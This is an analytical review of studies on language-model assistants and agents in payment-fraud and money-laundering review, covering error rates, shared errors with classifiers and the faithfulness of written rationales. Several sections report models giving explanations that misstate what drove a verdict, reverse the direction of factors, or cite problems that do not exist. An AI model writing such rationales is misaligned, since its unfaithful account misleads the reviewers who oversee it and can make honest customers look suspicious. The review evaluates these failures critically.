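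The 32% of valid new reasons is probably the most interesting result and the easiest to misread. The abstract accurately describes them as reasons that reviewers had not included in their notes. Elsewhere, Dahiphale and colleagues write that reviewers had overlooked or missed them, which doesn't follow. Reviewers write notes to justify a decision, so someone who has found three decisive signs of a scam has little reason to write down a fourth, even after noticing it. To show that reviewers had missed something, the researchers would have had to ask them to list everything they could find.

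The choice of cases probably helped the assistant as well. The researchers selected payments with good notes, and a case that a person can explain well is likely to be clearer than a typical one. They also refined the prompt repeatedly using reviewers' feedback, but don't say whether they did this on the same payments they later used for the test. If they did, the results would be somewhat too good. The 300 reasons come from only 40 payments, so a mistake about one payment could account for several of the incorrect reasons.

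Each payment has only one verdict, so the sample of verdicts is much smaller than the sample of reasons. The reported accuracy of 93.33% can't come from 40 payments, since 37 correct verdicts would be 92.5% and 38 would be 95%. It could come from 28 correct out of 30, 14 out of 15 or 42 out of 45. The researchers don't explain the discrepancy.

Taking 28 out of 30 as the likeliest, the Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives a range of plausible values for the true accuracy:

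(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the share of correct verdicts (28/30), n is the number of payments (30), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from 79% to 98%, so the assistant could be wrong about anywhere from one payment in fifty to about one in five. Even that range assumes that the payments were a random sample of what reviewers see, which they weren't.

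The paper also doesn't report whether the assistant's two mistakes were missed scams or false alarms, which are different problems. It doesn't report how many of the payments were scams either, so readers can't tell how accurate a reviewer would have been by calling every payment a scam.

The researchers acknowledge in the body of the paper that the verdict figure of 93.33% rests on a small sample and wasn't the main focus. But the abstract gives the figure without the number of payments, so a reader who learns that the classifier trained on millions of transactions could easily assume that the figure describes the classifier. It describes a different system, and the classifier had a precision of 30% on its much larger test.

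### Whether the assistant helped reviewers

Dahiphale and colleagues conclude that the assistant significantly improved both the efficiency and the accuracy of scam reviews. Their test gives very little support for the claim about accuracy. Participants judged the assistant's explanations, and the researchers don't report how often reviewers reached the right decision with or without it. They report that the 32% of new reasons did not change classification accuracy in these cases.

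The test doesn't show that extra reasons are useless. If the reviewers had already decided all these cases correctly, nothing the assistant wrote could have made their decisions more accurate. A fair test would need cases that reviewers working alone sometimes get wrong.

The evidence on speed is thin too. The researchers write that the new reasons reduced the time spent on reviews and let reviewers process more payments, but they don't say by how much or compare these reviewers with ones working unaided. Reviewers may well have been faster, but they may also have only felt faster because the explanations were clear, or saved time by checking less. A platform would want to know which before reducing its review team.

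Gabani argues that anyone claiming an assistant helps reviewers needs controlled evidence of how it affects their results and workflow, rather than scores for the model's output. Google could have assigned payments at random, as JD.com did, and compared the decisions and the time taken. It would have needed many more cases, because a trial needs about 430 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 90% to 95%.

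Testing whether reviewers catch the assistant's mistakes would be harder still, because the test needs enough mistakes. If the assistant was right about 28 of 30 payments, reviewers had only two wrong verdicts to catch. Researchers usually solve this problem by including wrong verdicts on purpose.

### What Google published next

Google's next paper on the subject dealt with the shortage of text by describing CASE, the chatbot that interviews people who report scams. Jaipuria and colleagues found that more than 45% of users who began an interview answered at least three follow-up questions, and that after launch the chatbot got users to explain how the scam worked 75.3% of the time. An interview can help a reviewer recognise the next payment to the same scammer, but it comes too late to stop the payment the victim reported.

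The paper's main result is a 21% improvement, but it is unclear what improved. In the abstract, Jaipuria and colleagues say they observed 21% more enforcement against scams. In the results, they project that recall, the share of real scams caught, will rise by around 21%. Enforcement can rise without recall rising if the platform mistakenly acts against more honest users. The recall figure is also a projection, which is weaker evidence than an observation.

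Google has since repeated the 21% figure in both forms. Bulusu (2025), in *Google Pay*, a company announcement, says the chatbot helped increase scam detection rates by 21%. The summary of an industry talk by Suri (2026), *An Agentic AI Framework for Enhancing Scam Intelligence in Digital Payments*, reports 21% more enforcement. Neither mentions the reviewer assistant, and Google doesn't appear to have published a larger test of it or said whether reviewers use it in their daily work.

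According to Google Cloud's list of model versions, Google retired the 2024 versions of Gemini Flash during 2025 and scheduled Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model behind CASE, for retirement on June 1, 2026. A current model would probably write better reasons and make fewer mistakes than Gemini Ultra did. Fewer mistakes would make it even harder to tell from 40 payments whether reviewers notice them.

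## How often are the models' own verdicts wrong?

In tests published in 2025 and 2026, investigation agents were wrong in 1% to 36% of cases. The choice of data probably explains much of that range. The lowest figure comes from simulated payments, half of them fraudulent, and the highest from real business accounts that even trained people found hard to judge. The tests also differ in how they determine the right answer, using a customer's later dispute, a simulator's label or an expert's opinion.

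### Language models against gradient-boosted trees

A language model's error rate is more informative when compared with that of gradient-boosted trees, the usual method for payment data. This method adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before it. It is fast and cheap to run, so a language model's verdict is worth having only if it is more accurate or draws on something the trees missed.

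Tan and colleagues ran the most realistic comparison, using nine weeks of payments from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Their test set had 16,140 payments, of which 813 (5.04%) were frauds, typically confirmed by a customer's dispute. They kept every confirmed fraud but only some of the honest payments, so fraud was more common than in live traffic. All the payments had already passed the company's existing checks. The comparison model was CatBoost, a version of gradient-boosted trees, with more than 100 input features.

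For confidentiality, the researchers published only each system's difference from CatBoost. But they also gave the share of payments that each system blocked, and this is enough to work out the actual figures, because

precision × share blocked = recall × fraud rate

CatBoost blocked 5.00% of payments, so its precision and recall must have been almost equal. Claude Sonnet 4.6, judging each payment by itself, blocked 2.16%, with precision 8.0 points lower than CatBoost's and recall 21.6 points lower. These figures are consistent only if CatBoost's precision and recall were about 32%, which also fits the other systems' results.

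| System | Share blocked | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost, trained once | 5.0% | 32% | 32% |
| CatBoost, retrained monthly | 5.0% | 36% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4, payment only | 10.3% | 14% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, payment only | 9.7% | 13% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, payment only | 2.2% | 24% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the customer's recent payments | 6.0% | 31% | 37% |
| Full system, with rules updated weekly | 6.1% | 37% | 44% |

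Most of the payments each system blocked were legitimate, and each system missed more than half of the fraud. These frauds had already got past the company's other defences, which makes the high miss rate less surprising.

A language model given only the payment did clearly worse than the tree-based models. When Sonnet was also given up to 15 of the customer's recent payments, it roughly matched CatBoost. But a small neural network trained on a similar history did almost as well as Sonnet, so the history may explain much of the gain, rather than the language model.

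Sonnet's verdicts depended on the content of the customer's history. For customers with at least three earlier payments, it blocked 4.5% of payments when it had the right history and 60.6% when the researchers substituted another customer's. A software fault that attached the wrong history would therefore make its verdicts unreliable.

The language model and the trees also failed on partly different payments. In the eighth week, fraudsters made a burst of 206 small payments. Sonnet with history had a catch rate on these 38 percentage points higher than CatBoost trained once, while retraining CatBoost monthly raised its rate by only 9 points. On 55 frauds of a high-value type, however, Sonnet's catch rate was 16 points lower than CatBoost's.

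Newer models may not do better. Tan and colleagues report that later releases of Opus, Sonnet and GPT did worse on this test.

In their earlier study of public datasets, Tan and colleagues compared six freely downloadable language models with XGBoost, another version of gradient-boosted trees, and with TabM, a neural network designed for tables. The most useful of the four datasets is IEEE-CIS, which contains real payments with hundreds of features. The test used 8,000 of these payments, of which about 280 (3.5%) were labeled as fraud.

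The best language model, GPT-OSS-120B, had a precision of 64% and a recall of 68% when the prompt included similar past cases. Without them, it had a precision of 3% and a recall of 8%. XGBoost had a precision of 67% and a recall of 82%, and TabM had 88% and 76%. Results on two of the other datasets are much less certain because each test set contained only 13 or 14 frauds, so catching one more would raise recall by 7 or 8 points.

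### The FAA framework's 500 investigations

Shuster, Zaloof and colleagues (2025), in *FAA Framework*, report far better results, with precision and recall of 98% to 99%. Their system, the "fraud analyst assistant", investigates one card payment at a time:

1. The agent receives a transaction number and looks up the payment in the card database.
2. In the planning phase, it reviews the evidence so far and chooses what to find out next. It might decide to compare the amount with the cardholder's usual spending.
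3. In the information-gathering phase, it writes and runs code that queries the database or draws a chart.
4. In the analysis phase, it interprets the result, with help from a model that can read charts. If it still lacks enough evidence, it goes back to planning.
5. It selects the important evidence and writes a report.
6. A separate agent reads the report and labels the payment fraudulent or legitimate.

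The researchers tested the system on 250 fraudulent and 250 legitimate payments from each of two simulated datasets, Sparkov and CCTD. The published rates work out to 246 frauds caught and six legitimate payments wrongly flagged on Sparkov, and 248 caught and three wrongly flagged on CCTD.

These figures are a poor guide to performance in a live queue. A simulator produces fraud from set patterns, which are probably easier to detect than fraud by people trying to avoid detection. The even split between fraudulent and honest payments also raises precision. In the full Sparkov dataset, about 1 payment in 190 is fraudulent, and at that rate the same system would have a precision of about 18%. The researchers compared their results with those of predictive models tested on the full datasets, but acknowledge that the two aren't directly comparable.

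In a more useful test, added in a later version of the paper, Shuster and colleagues trained an existing fraud model, FraudGT, and gave the agent only the 1,500 payments, out of about half a million, that scored closest to the model's threshold. When the agent's decisions replaced the model's on those payments, recall rose from 68.0% to 74.3% on Sparkov and from 68.7% to 79.0% on CCTD, and false alarms fell. An agent can therefore correct a classifier, at least on simulated fraud. But the combined system still missed about a quarter of the fraud on Sparkov and a fifth on CCTD, presumably in large part because those payments scored well below the threshold and were never sent to the agent.

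The researchers had no fraud expert to assess the reports, so they used two other language models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate each piece of evidence for relevance, effect on suspicion, novelty and consistency with the rest of the report. Both models rated all the evidence as relevant and consistent, and 71% to 72% of it as having a strong effect on suspicion.

None of the four ratings measures whether the evidence was true. If the agent misread a database query early on and built the rest of its case on the mistake, the report could still score well on all four. Gabani points out that the evaluation also left out speed, cost per decision, calibration and resistance to deliberate deception. The researchers did count the tokens (short pieces of text) that the agent processed, which came to over 200,000 per investigation with the chart reader switched on. No human analysts took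 part, so the test can't show whether the reports would help an analyst decide.

### An agent that repeated the classifier's errors

An agent can also make a classifier's decisions worse. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, from July 2026, tested an agent that could see an XGBoost classifier's score. The agent got 39 of 60 cases right, while the classifier alone got 43.

The data came from PaySim, a simulation of mobile money payments in which 0.13% are fraudulent, and the simulator's labels were treated as correct. On the full test set of about 1.27 million payments, the basic classifier ranked fraud well, with an average precision of 0.77 (a measure of how consistently frauds rank above honest payments, where 1 is perfect). On a fixed set of 103,165 hard cases, which the classifier had scored between 0.2 and 0.8, average precision was only 0.006, compared with about 0.002 for random ranking.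 Adding a measure of how unusual each payment was raised average precision on these cases to 0.014.

Those two sets tested classifiers with different features. The agent itself faced only 60 hard cases, 30 of them fraudulent. It ran on Llama 3.3 70B, an old model by the standards of late 2026, and had four sources of evidence: the payment's details, the classifier's score with the features that moved it most, the links between accounts, and the distance to similar labelled cases. The published counts give this breakdown:

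| | Agent right | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 37 | 6 |
| Classifier wrong | 2 | 15 |

The agent corrected two of the classifier's errors, repeated the other 15 and introduced six of its own. The eight disagreements are too few to show that the agent was worse than the classifier, because a split at least this uneven would occur 29% of the time if each was equally likely to favour either one. The repeated errors are harder to attribute to chance, since the two would have been wrong together only about six times if their errors were independent.

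In all eight disagreements, the classifier rated the payment as probably fraudulent and the agent cleared it because it was closer to a known honest case than to a known fraud. One of these payments was a withdrawal of 411,566.70 involving an account that had received money from nine senders. The classifier put the probability of fraud at 0.677. The agent called this score the strongest evidence but cleared the payment, which was fraudulent.

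The study sent a case to a person only if the agent flagged it for help or disagreed with a confident classifier. The classifier counted as confident if its score was at most 0.35 or at least 0.65.

The agent never requested help, and the classifier was confident in only two of the eight disagreements. The agent's verdict settled the other six, four of them wrongly. The 15 cases that both models got wrong also went through, because the rule only catches disagreements. Sending all eight disagreements to human reviewers would still have left 15 errors among the 52 automatic decisions (29%).

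The study attributes the agent's poor performance partly to its tools, which all drew on the same classifier and features. Shuster and colleagues' agent could write its own database queries, which may be one reason it improved on a classifier's decisions. But the two studies also used different models and different simulated data, so this is only a plausible explanation.

### Two tests outside payment review

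Two other studies from 2026 are informative, although one is about money-laundering alerts and the other is about hijacked advertising accounts, rather than ordinary payment review.

In April, *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* reported a test on simulated money-laundering alerts modelled on data from the bank Spar Nord. The labels came from the simulation, and the paper doesn't give the share of suspicious alerts in the test set.

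| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 18% | 78% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 42% | 66% |
| Language model alone | 31% | 60% |
| Language model with retrieved evidence | 49% | 73% |
| The same, with extra checks on its reasoning | 53% | 75% |

The language model beat the tree-based models only when it had access to policy documents, customer records and similar past cases. The tree-based models had only summary figures for each alert, so the language model's better evidence could account for the whole difference. Even the best version of the language model was wrong about nearly half of the alerts it escalated, and it missed a quarter of the suspicious ones.

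In the second study, unlike the payment studies, human reviewers judged the same cases as the model. *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (Palma, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent at Meta that looks for hijacked business advertising accounts. The test used 397 difficult accounts, with expert judgement as the source of truth. The paper gives the number of hijacked accounts as 60 in one place and 50 (12.6%) elsewhere, but its results fit 50.

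| Who or what decided | Hijacked accounts found (of 50) | Other accounts wrongly flagged (of 347) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 46 | 138 |
| Trained human reviewers | 26 | 25 |
| Gradient-boosted trees, using the agent's evidence | 19 | 20 |
| Learned rules and probabilities, using the agent's evidence | 33 | 41 |

Three of every four accounts that the agent flagged had not been hijacked, although it was instructed to assume innocence unless the evidence was strong. In 109 of the 138 false alarms, the account had changed its advertisements, language or target countries, as legitimate businesses often do. The human reviewers raised far fewer false alarms but missed almost half of the hijacked accounts.

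Palma and colleagues conclude that the agent collects evidence well but interprets it poorly. They kept its evidence and had a system of learned rules and probabilities make the decision. This system raised 97 fewer false alarms than the agent but missed 13 more hijackings. On a measure that combines both kinds of error, it was significantly better than the agent but not significantly better than the human reviewers.

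The researchers scored the agent against expert judgement, but they also built its checklist from questions that experts use. If the experts are wrong about a warning sign, the agent may make the same mistake and be marked correct.

At Meta, the system makes routine decisions automatically. People review only some of the accounts that the company manages closely, where a false alarm would do the most damage, so no reviewer can catch a mistake on any other account.

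### When the score and the assistant agree

A payment reviewer often sees two opinions, the classifier's score and the assistant's verdict, and will naturally feel more confident when they match. How much more confident the reviewer should be depends on how often the two are wrong together:

chance that an agreed verdict is right = both right / (both right + both wrong)

In the 60 PaySim cases, the agent and the classifier agreed on 52 verdicts, of which 37 (71%) were right. The classifier alone was right 72% of the time, so the agent's agreement did not make a verdict more likely to be right. If their individual accuracies had been the same but their errors had been independent, an agreed verdict would have been right about 82% of the time.

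The average error rate doesn't show how many errors an assistant shares with the classifier. Suppose a classifier is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and a firm is choosing between two assistants that are also wrong in 100 each. Assistant A shares 10 of the classifier's errors, and assistant B shares 80.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where it disagrees with the classifier | 180 | 40 |
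| Classifier errors that it contradicts | 90 | 20 |
| Error rate when the two agree | 1.2% | 8.3% |

Both assistants are 90% accurate, but a reviewer who looks closely only at disagreements could catch 90 of the classifier's errors with A and 20 with B. B might still be more popular, because it would seldom contradict the score and reviewers would get through the queue faster.

An assistant and a classifier can make the same errors because the assistant sees the classifier's score, as the agents at Meta and in the PaySim study did, or because both systems use the same data. Language models can also share errors when they retrieve the same past cases. In Tan and colleagues' own PaySim test, all six language models caught 11 of 13 frauds when they had similar past cases to consult. For the other two frauds, every retrieved case was legitimate, and the models tended to follow the majority of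 those cases. A reviewer who consulted all six would have seen them agree, but all six would have been relying on the same misleading search.

A second language model is a weak check on the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar overlap in mistakes between language models and specialised decision models that judged work against a rubric. Neither study tested fraud, but the two language models that rated Shuster and colleagues' evidence could also share mistakes.

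Agreement between the assistant and the classifier is stronger evidence when the assistant has used information that the classifier lacked. For example, Monzo's questionnaire gives its language model the customer's account of the payment, which no transaction score contains. If the assistant has only reread the classifier's inputs, a reviewer should treat the two matching answers as little more evidence than one.

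## Can a reviewer trust the reasons the model gives?

A verdict alone gives a reviewer nothing to check, so most assistants also write a rationale. Language models write fluently whether or not they are right, however, and Gabani lists the reliability of rationales among the areas of fraud review with the weakest evidence. A reviewer can ask three separate questions about a rationale:

- Factual accuracy: are the stated facts in the case file?
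- Support: do those facts support the verdict?
- Faithfulness: do they describe what produced the score?

A rationale can be accurate and well supported without being faithful. Suppose a classifier gives an online purchase an 81% probability of fraud. A language model explains that the customer added the delivery address 20 minutes before buying, and that the £640 price is four times their usual spending. Both facts are in the file, and both are sensible reasons to suspect fraud. But this is how each input moved the score, in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)):

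| Input | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Starting point (an average payment, 10% risk) | −2.20 |
| Bank that issued the card | +2.90 |
| Time of day | +0.60 |
| New delivery address | +0.10 |
| Amount | +0.05 |
| Total (81% risk) | +1.45 |

Nearly all of the score came from the issuing bank, perhaps because criminals had recently stolen many of its cards. The probability would be 19% without the bank's contribution, but still 79% without the address and the amount.

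Suppose the reviewer finds an old message in which the customer mentions moving house. A reviewer who believes the rationale will think the main reason for the high score has gone, and may approve the payment. But the message only explains the address, and doesn't show whether the card is stolen.

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) makes the same distinction between reasons that sound plausible and reasons that drove a prediction. Plausible reasons can still be useful, because a true and relevant fact helps the reviewer even if the classifier ignored it. Faithfulness matters when the reviewer decides how much weight to give the score, or when someone investigates why the classifier keeps making the same mistake.

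### How OCBC turns a score into a rationale

The contributions in the table are feature attributions. SHAP, the most common way to calculate them, measures how much each input changes a prediction, averaged over all combinations of the other inputs. The contributions add up to the classifier's output, as they do in the example.

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how OCBC, a bank in Singapore, uses a language model to write rationales from such lists. The bank's system looks for money mules, people whose accounts receive money from fraud victims and quickly pass it on.

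1. Gradient-boosted trees score each customer using 280 inputs, such as how many people have paid the customer in the past 180 days.
2. SHAP divides the score among the inputs, and the system keeps the ten with the largest contributions.
3. A language model receives the name, value, contribution and direction of each of the ten, with typical and high values for comparison. It runs on the bank's own hardware, so customer data stays in the bank.
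4. The prompt tells the model to list red flags, cite evidence for each, use only those ten inputs and avoid speculation.
5. An analyst reads the result and investigates the customer.

The ten inputs may leave much of the score unexplained. Across 400 customers, the 15 most influential inputs accounted for only about 46% of the total size of all contributions.

To choose a language model, the researchers tried three open ones on 20 alerts that analysts had already confirmed as mules. Evaluators scored each rationale from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written it.

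| | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.20 | 3.65 | 2.55 |
| Fit with known mule behaviour | 3.50 | 3.35 | 2.75 |
| Completeness | 2.90 | 3.30 | 2.80 |
| Usefulness for an analyst's write-up | 3.35 | 3.35 | 2.60 |
| Seconds per alert | 5.7 | 20.2 | 40.4 |

The bank chose GPT-OSS-120B, which was the most accurate and fastest of the three models but often left out things an analyst would expect. It listed an average of 2.8 red flags per alert, compared with 3.35 for Qwen. All three models sometimes exaggerated SHAP values, occasionally by a factor of ten, and misread the ratio of money coming in to money going out.

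A score of 4.20 is hard to interpret, because the researchers don't say how many statements were wrong. Google counted the errors when it tested its own payment assistant, and found that 6% of reasons were incorrect. The choice of alerts is a bigger problem, because all 20 customers really were mules. A model that made every customer look guilty could have scored well. The test can't show whether the rationales would be accurate for an innocent customer, which is when an analyst most needs them to be.

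The model's rationales can be hard to check. One of the paper's samples includes the statement that "the entity has been around for a considerable time (over 32 years)" and a suggestion that someone may be using established accounts for crime. The 32 years may be the customer's age, since the classifier's most influential input overall is the number of days since the customer's birth. The statement could also be correct, because the classifier also has the length of the customer's relationship with the bank. An analyst would have to open the record to find out.

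### Whether the rationales improved OCBC's results

OCBC used the whole system for a month with three full-time analysts. The old system, a set of five rule-based reports, had produced 211 alerts a month, of which analysts confirmed 61% as mules. The new one produced 302, and the share confirmed rose to 89%. That works out to about 269 confirmed mules a month instead of 129, and 33 false alarms instead of 82. (Elsewhere the paper describes analysts reviewing 100 cases a week for four weeks, which would be 400 cases, and it doesn't explain the difference.)

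Most of this improvement almost certainly comes from the new classifier. It selects the customers before the language model writes anything, so the rationales can't have increased the number of alerts.

The model's rationales could have affected the 89% share of alerts confirmed, because the analysts who read them also decided which customers were mules. A clear rationale might help an analyst recognise a real mule, but a persuasive one might lead the analyst to confirm an innocent customer as a mule, and either would raise the share. To separate these effects from the classifier's, the bank would have needed to give some analysts the same alerts without rationales and then check the confirmed cases independently.

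The analysts liked the rationales. In feedback sessions they said that reading them took less effort than interpreting the SHAP charts in an earlier version, and that they could tell sooner whether an alert was plausible. They also valued warnings about things they didn't usually monitor. This feedback is a good reason to prefer rationales to charts, but the analysts were reporting their own impressions to the bank that had built the system. The researchers didn't time the reviews or measure the analysts' accuracy with and without the rationales.

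### Reasons that point the wrong way

OCBC's scores also don't show how often a rationale gets the direction of an effect wrong, for example by listing something that lowered the fraud score as a reason for suspicion. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) measured this outside fraud review, by having five language models explain 400 unfavourable decisions about loans, jobs and education. Each prompt included the SHAP values of the three most influential inputs, so the models only had to report them correctly.

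| Model | Values correct | Directions correct | Order of importance correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

GPT-4o mini got almost all the facts right but more than a quarter of the directions wrong. A reviewer who checked its rationales against the case file would find few errors and could easily conclude that the rationales were reliable.

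In 86% of the direction errors, the model presented something that had helped the applicant as a reason for the unfavourable decision. The two smallest models did this with more than half of the favourable inputs, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one set of German loan records, having no checking account counted in the applicant's favour, and GPT-4o mini never described this correctly. When all the main inputs were favourable, some models cited problems that didn't exist, such as past difficulties in the records of students who had never failed a class.

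An assistant that explains fraud alerts is in a similar position, because it has to justify a decision that someone is suspicious. If it makes the same kind of error, it might list a customer's long history with a payee as a warning sign even though that history lowered the classifier's score. Such mistakes would make honest customers look more suspicious than the classifier had rated them. A larger model seems to avoid most of these mistakes, but the test didn't include any of the three models that OCBC tried.

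Strict instructions may not be enough to prevent such errors. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) gave a language model the four main reasons for a loan applicant's risk score, including whether each had raised or lowered it. In the one case they audited, the model said three factors had raised the risk when they had lowered it. The model was tiny by current standards, and one case can't show how often this happens. Still, they sensibly conclude that firms should check the text after the model has written it, because a prompt can't guarantee what the model will write.

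Pratama and Tseng also compared SHAP with LIME, another attribution method. Eight of the ten most important inputs were the same under both methods, but their rankings were quite different. So a rationale that matches SHAP perfectly reflects one estimate of what drove the score, and another method might give a somewhat different estimate.

### Checking the text against recorded evidence

Some of this checking can be automated. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system in which a checker extracts the rank, direction and value given for each input in the finished rationale. It compares these with the SHAP table and reports every mismatch so that the writing model can correct the text. The checker can also make mistakes. Van den Bulck and colleagues used a language model for the same kind of extraction, and when they inspected 100 rationales by hand, they found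 that it had read 94 entirely correctly.

Dou and Cao (2026) use a similar check in *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences*. Their five-step workflow addresses a question that fraud analysts often ask: why did this payment get a different score from others like it?

1. A program finds the ten past payments that are most similar to the target, among those whose scores differ from its score by at least 0.2.
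2. For each input, it subtracts the average SHAP contribution in those ten payments from the contribution in the target.
3. It compares the results with the inputs' usual effects across many payments, and gives every piece of evidence an identification number.
4. A language model writes an explanation, citing the numbers.
5. A fixed program, with no language model in it, checks the format and whether the recorded evidence backs each claim. If the explanation fails, the language model gets one chance to correct it.

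The subtraction in step 2 shows which risk factors set a payment apart from similar ones. In the invented example, the issuing bank added 2.90 to the score and the time of day added 0.60. Suppose the averages for ten similar payments were 0.10 and 0.55, which leaves differences of 2.80 for the bank and 0.05 for the time of day. The bank then explains most of the gap in scores, since the late hour added about as much to the similar payments' scores on average.

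Dou and Cao tested the workflow on 300 simulated payments. They ran each payment three times through the workflow and three times through the same language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with the same files and question but no guidance.

| | Unguided (900 runs) | With the workflow (900 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a set of comparison payments | 43.2% | 100% |
| Comparison payments met the rules | 1.8% | 100% |
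| Used SHAP | 52.8% | 100% |
| Compared the payment with the classifier's usual behaviour | 0.8% | 100% |
| Linked claims to numbered evidence | 0% | 100% |

One payment with a score of 0.93 shows why the choice of comparison matters. The unguided model compared it with payments that also averaged 0.93, and gave the amount as the strongest reason for the score. This reasonably explained why the score was high, but the question was why it differed from other scores. The workflow compared the payment with others averaging 0.38. The amount had raised the risk of those payments too, so it couldn't explain the difference. The customer's average spending over the past day and week explained more of it.

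The percentages make the workflow look better than the test justifies. Nobody had told the unguided model to choose payments with a score gap of 0.2 or to number its evidence, so it did neither. The test shows that the workflow makes a language model follow a procedure very consistently, but not how often the unguided explanations were wrong. No analysts took part, so the test also doesn't show whether they would decide better with the guided explanations.

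This kind of check mainly tests factual accuracy and, if the evidence includes attributions, faithfulness. It doesn't test whether the facts justify declining a payment, so the reviewer still has to judge that. An explanation that matches the record can also be misleading if the record itself is misleading, because some of the payment memos and customer messages that the model reads are written by people who may be fraudsters.

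### When a language model explains its own verdict

In the systems above, a language model explains another model's score, and a program can compare the explanation with the scoring model's attributions. When a language model explains its own verdict, the reviewer usually has no evidence of what influenced the verdict other than the explanation itself.

Researchers can calculate SHAP values for a language model by asking it about the same case many times, changing different inputs each time. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) calculated them for four small open models that predicted bankruptcies, loan repayments and expiring licences. They also asked each model whether each input made the outcome more likely, less likely or neither. When the models also had to give a reason, their answers matched their SHAP values between 29% and 57% of the time,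 depending on the model. Guessing would match 33% of the time. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) also found that models' explanations of loan risk often did not match their SHAP values.

These models are old and small, and the questions in the first study were about each input in general rather than its effect in a particular case. The results are a reason for caution, but they don't show how often a current assistant's rationales would be wrong.

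Checking every rationale this way would also be expensive. A case with 21 inputs took about 440 calls to the language model. Tan and colleagues paid 1.8 cents per rating for Claude Sonnet 4.6. At that price per call, checking one such payment would cost about $8. A firm could afford to check a sample but probably not a whole queue.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found more encouraging results with 18 newer models. Their test is based on the idea that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. For example, if an assistant clears a payment "because the customer has paid this person before", a reader should expect it to be more likely to flag a similar payment to a new payee.

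The researchers took 7,000 pairs of similar cases, mostly from tables of medical, employment and financial data. Five other language models tried to predict each model's answer to the second case from its answer to the first, with and without its explanation. The researchers then calculated how many of the prediction errors the explanation removed:

share of errors removed = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

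If accuracy rose from 75% to 83%, for instance, the explanation would have removed 32% of the errors. The actual figures ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations contained information about how the models decided. A model's own explanation was more useful than one written by a different model, even a stronger one. A firm that has a second model explain the first model's verdict may therefore lose some of that information.

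But some explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the second case wrong after reading them. This happened about 6% to 9% of the time with the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 models with reported figures, and up to 15% with the smallest open models. Larger commercial models weren't clearly better than smaller ones. None of the cases involved fraud, and people might be harder or easier to mislead than the predictors.

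Another test is to remove evidence the model cited and run the case again. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* did this on simulated money-laundering alerts. In the best version of the system, 98% of citations referred to evidence that existed, and the cited evidence supported 88% of sentences. When the researchers removed an important piece of evidence, the system responded as it should have only 76% of the time. Some of the other cases may be harmless, since a verdict can rest on several good reasons and still hold without one of them. But some citations probably had no effect on the verdict, and a reviewer who looked them up would have found nothing wrong.

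A rationale can also accurately state a bad reason. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, the agent cleared a fraudulent withdrawal and said it was closer to a known honest case (a distance of 0.014) than to a known fraud (0.072). Those distances were correct, and they probably did decide the verdict, since the agent relied on such distances every time it overruled the classifier. But similarity to one honest payment is poor evidence that a payment is honest, and the agent had also seen the two inputs that most moved the classifier's score, both of which pointed towards fraud. The agent often wrote a coherent rationale even when it was wrong to overrule the classifier.

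## Do scores and explanations help professional fraud analysts?

An accurate explanation can still have no effect on an analyst's decisions. To test whether it helps, researchers have to compare analysts' decisions on similar payments with and without it. Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software, ran two such experiments with university partners, using payments from the autumn of 2019. Both came before language-model assistants, so the explanations were lists of features rather than written reasons. The experiments are still the closest controlled evidence on payment review, but their results conflict on whether a risk score makes analysts more or less accurate.

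### The first experiment

Jesus and colleagues worked with three professional analysts who already used the online merchant's fraud system. They took 1,300 payments from the merchant's review band, chosen so that half were fraudulent, and asked the analysts to approve or decline each one. The experiment had three stages, always in the same order:

1. For 200 payments, the analysts saw only the payment data.
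2. For another 200, they also saw the model's risk score.
3. For the remaining 900, they also saw an explanation of the score.

Each explanation listed the six features that had changed the score most, with those that raised the risk in red and those that lowered it in green. SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter (a method for models built from decision trees, like the merchant's) each generated 300 explanations.

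| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds declined | Honest payments declined | Time per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |

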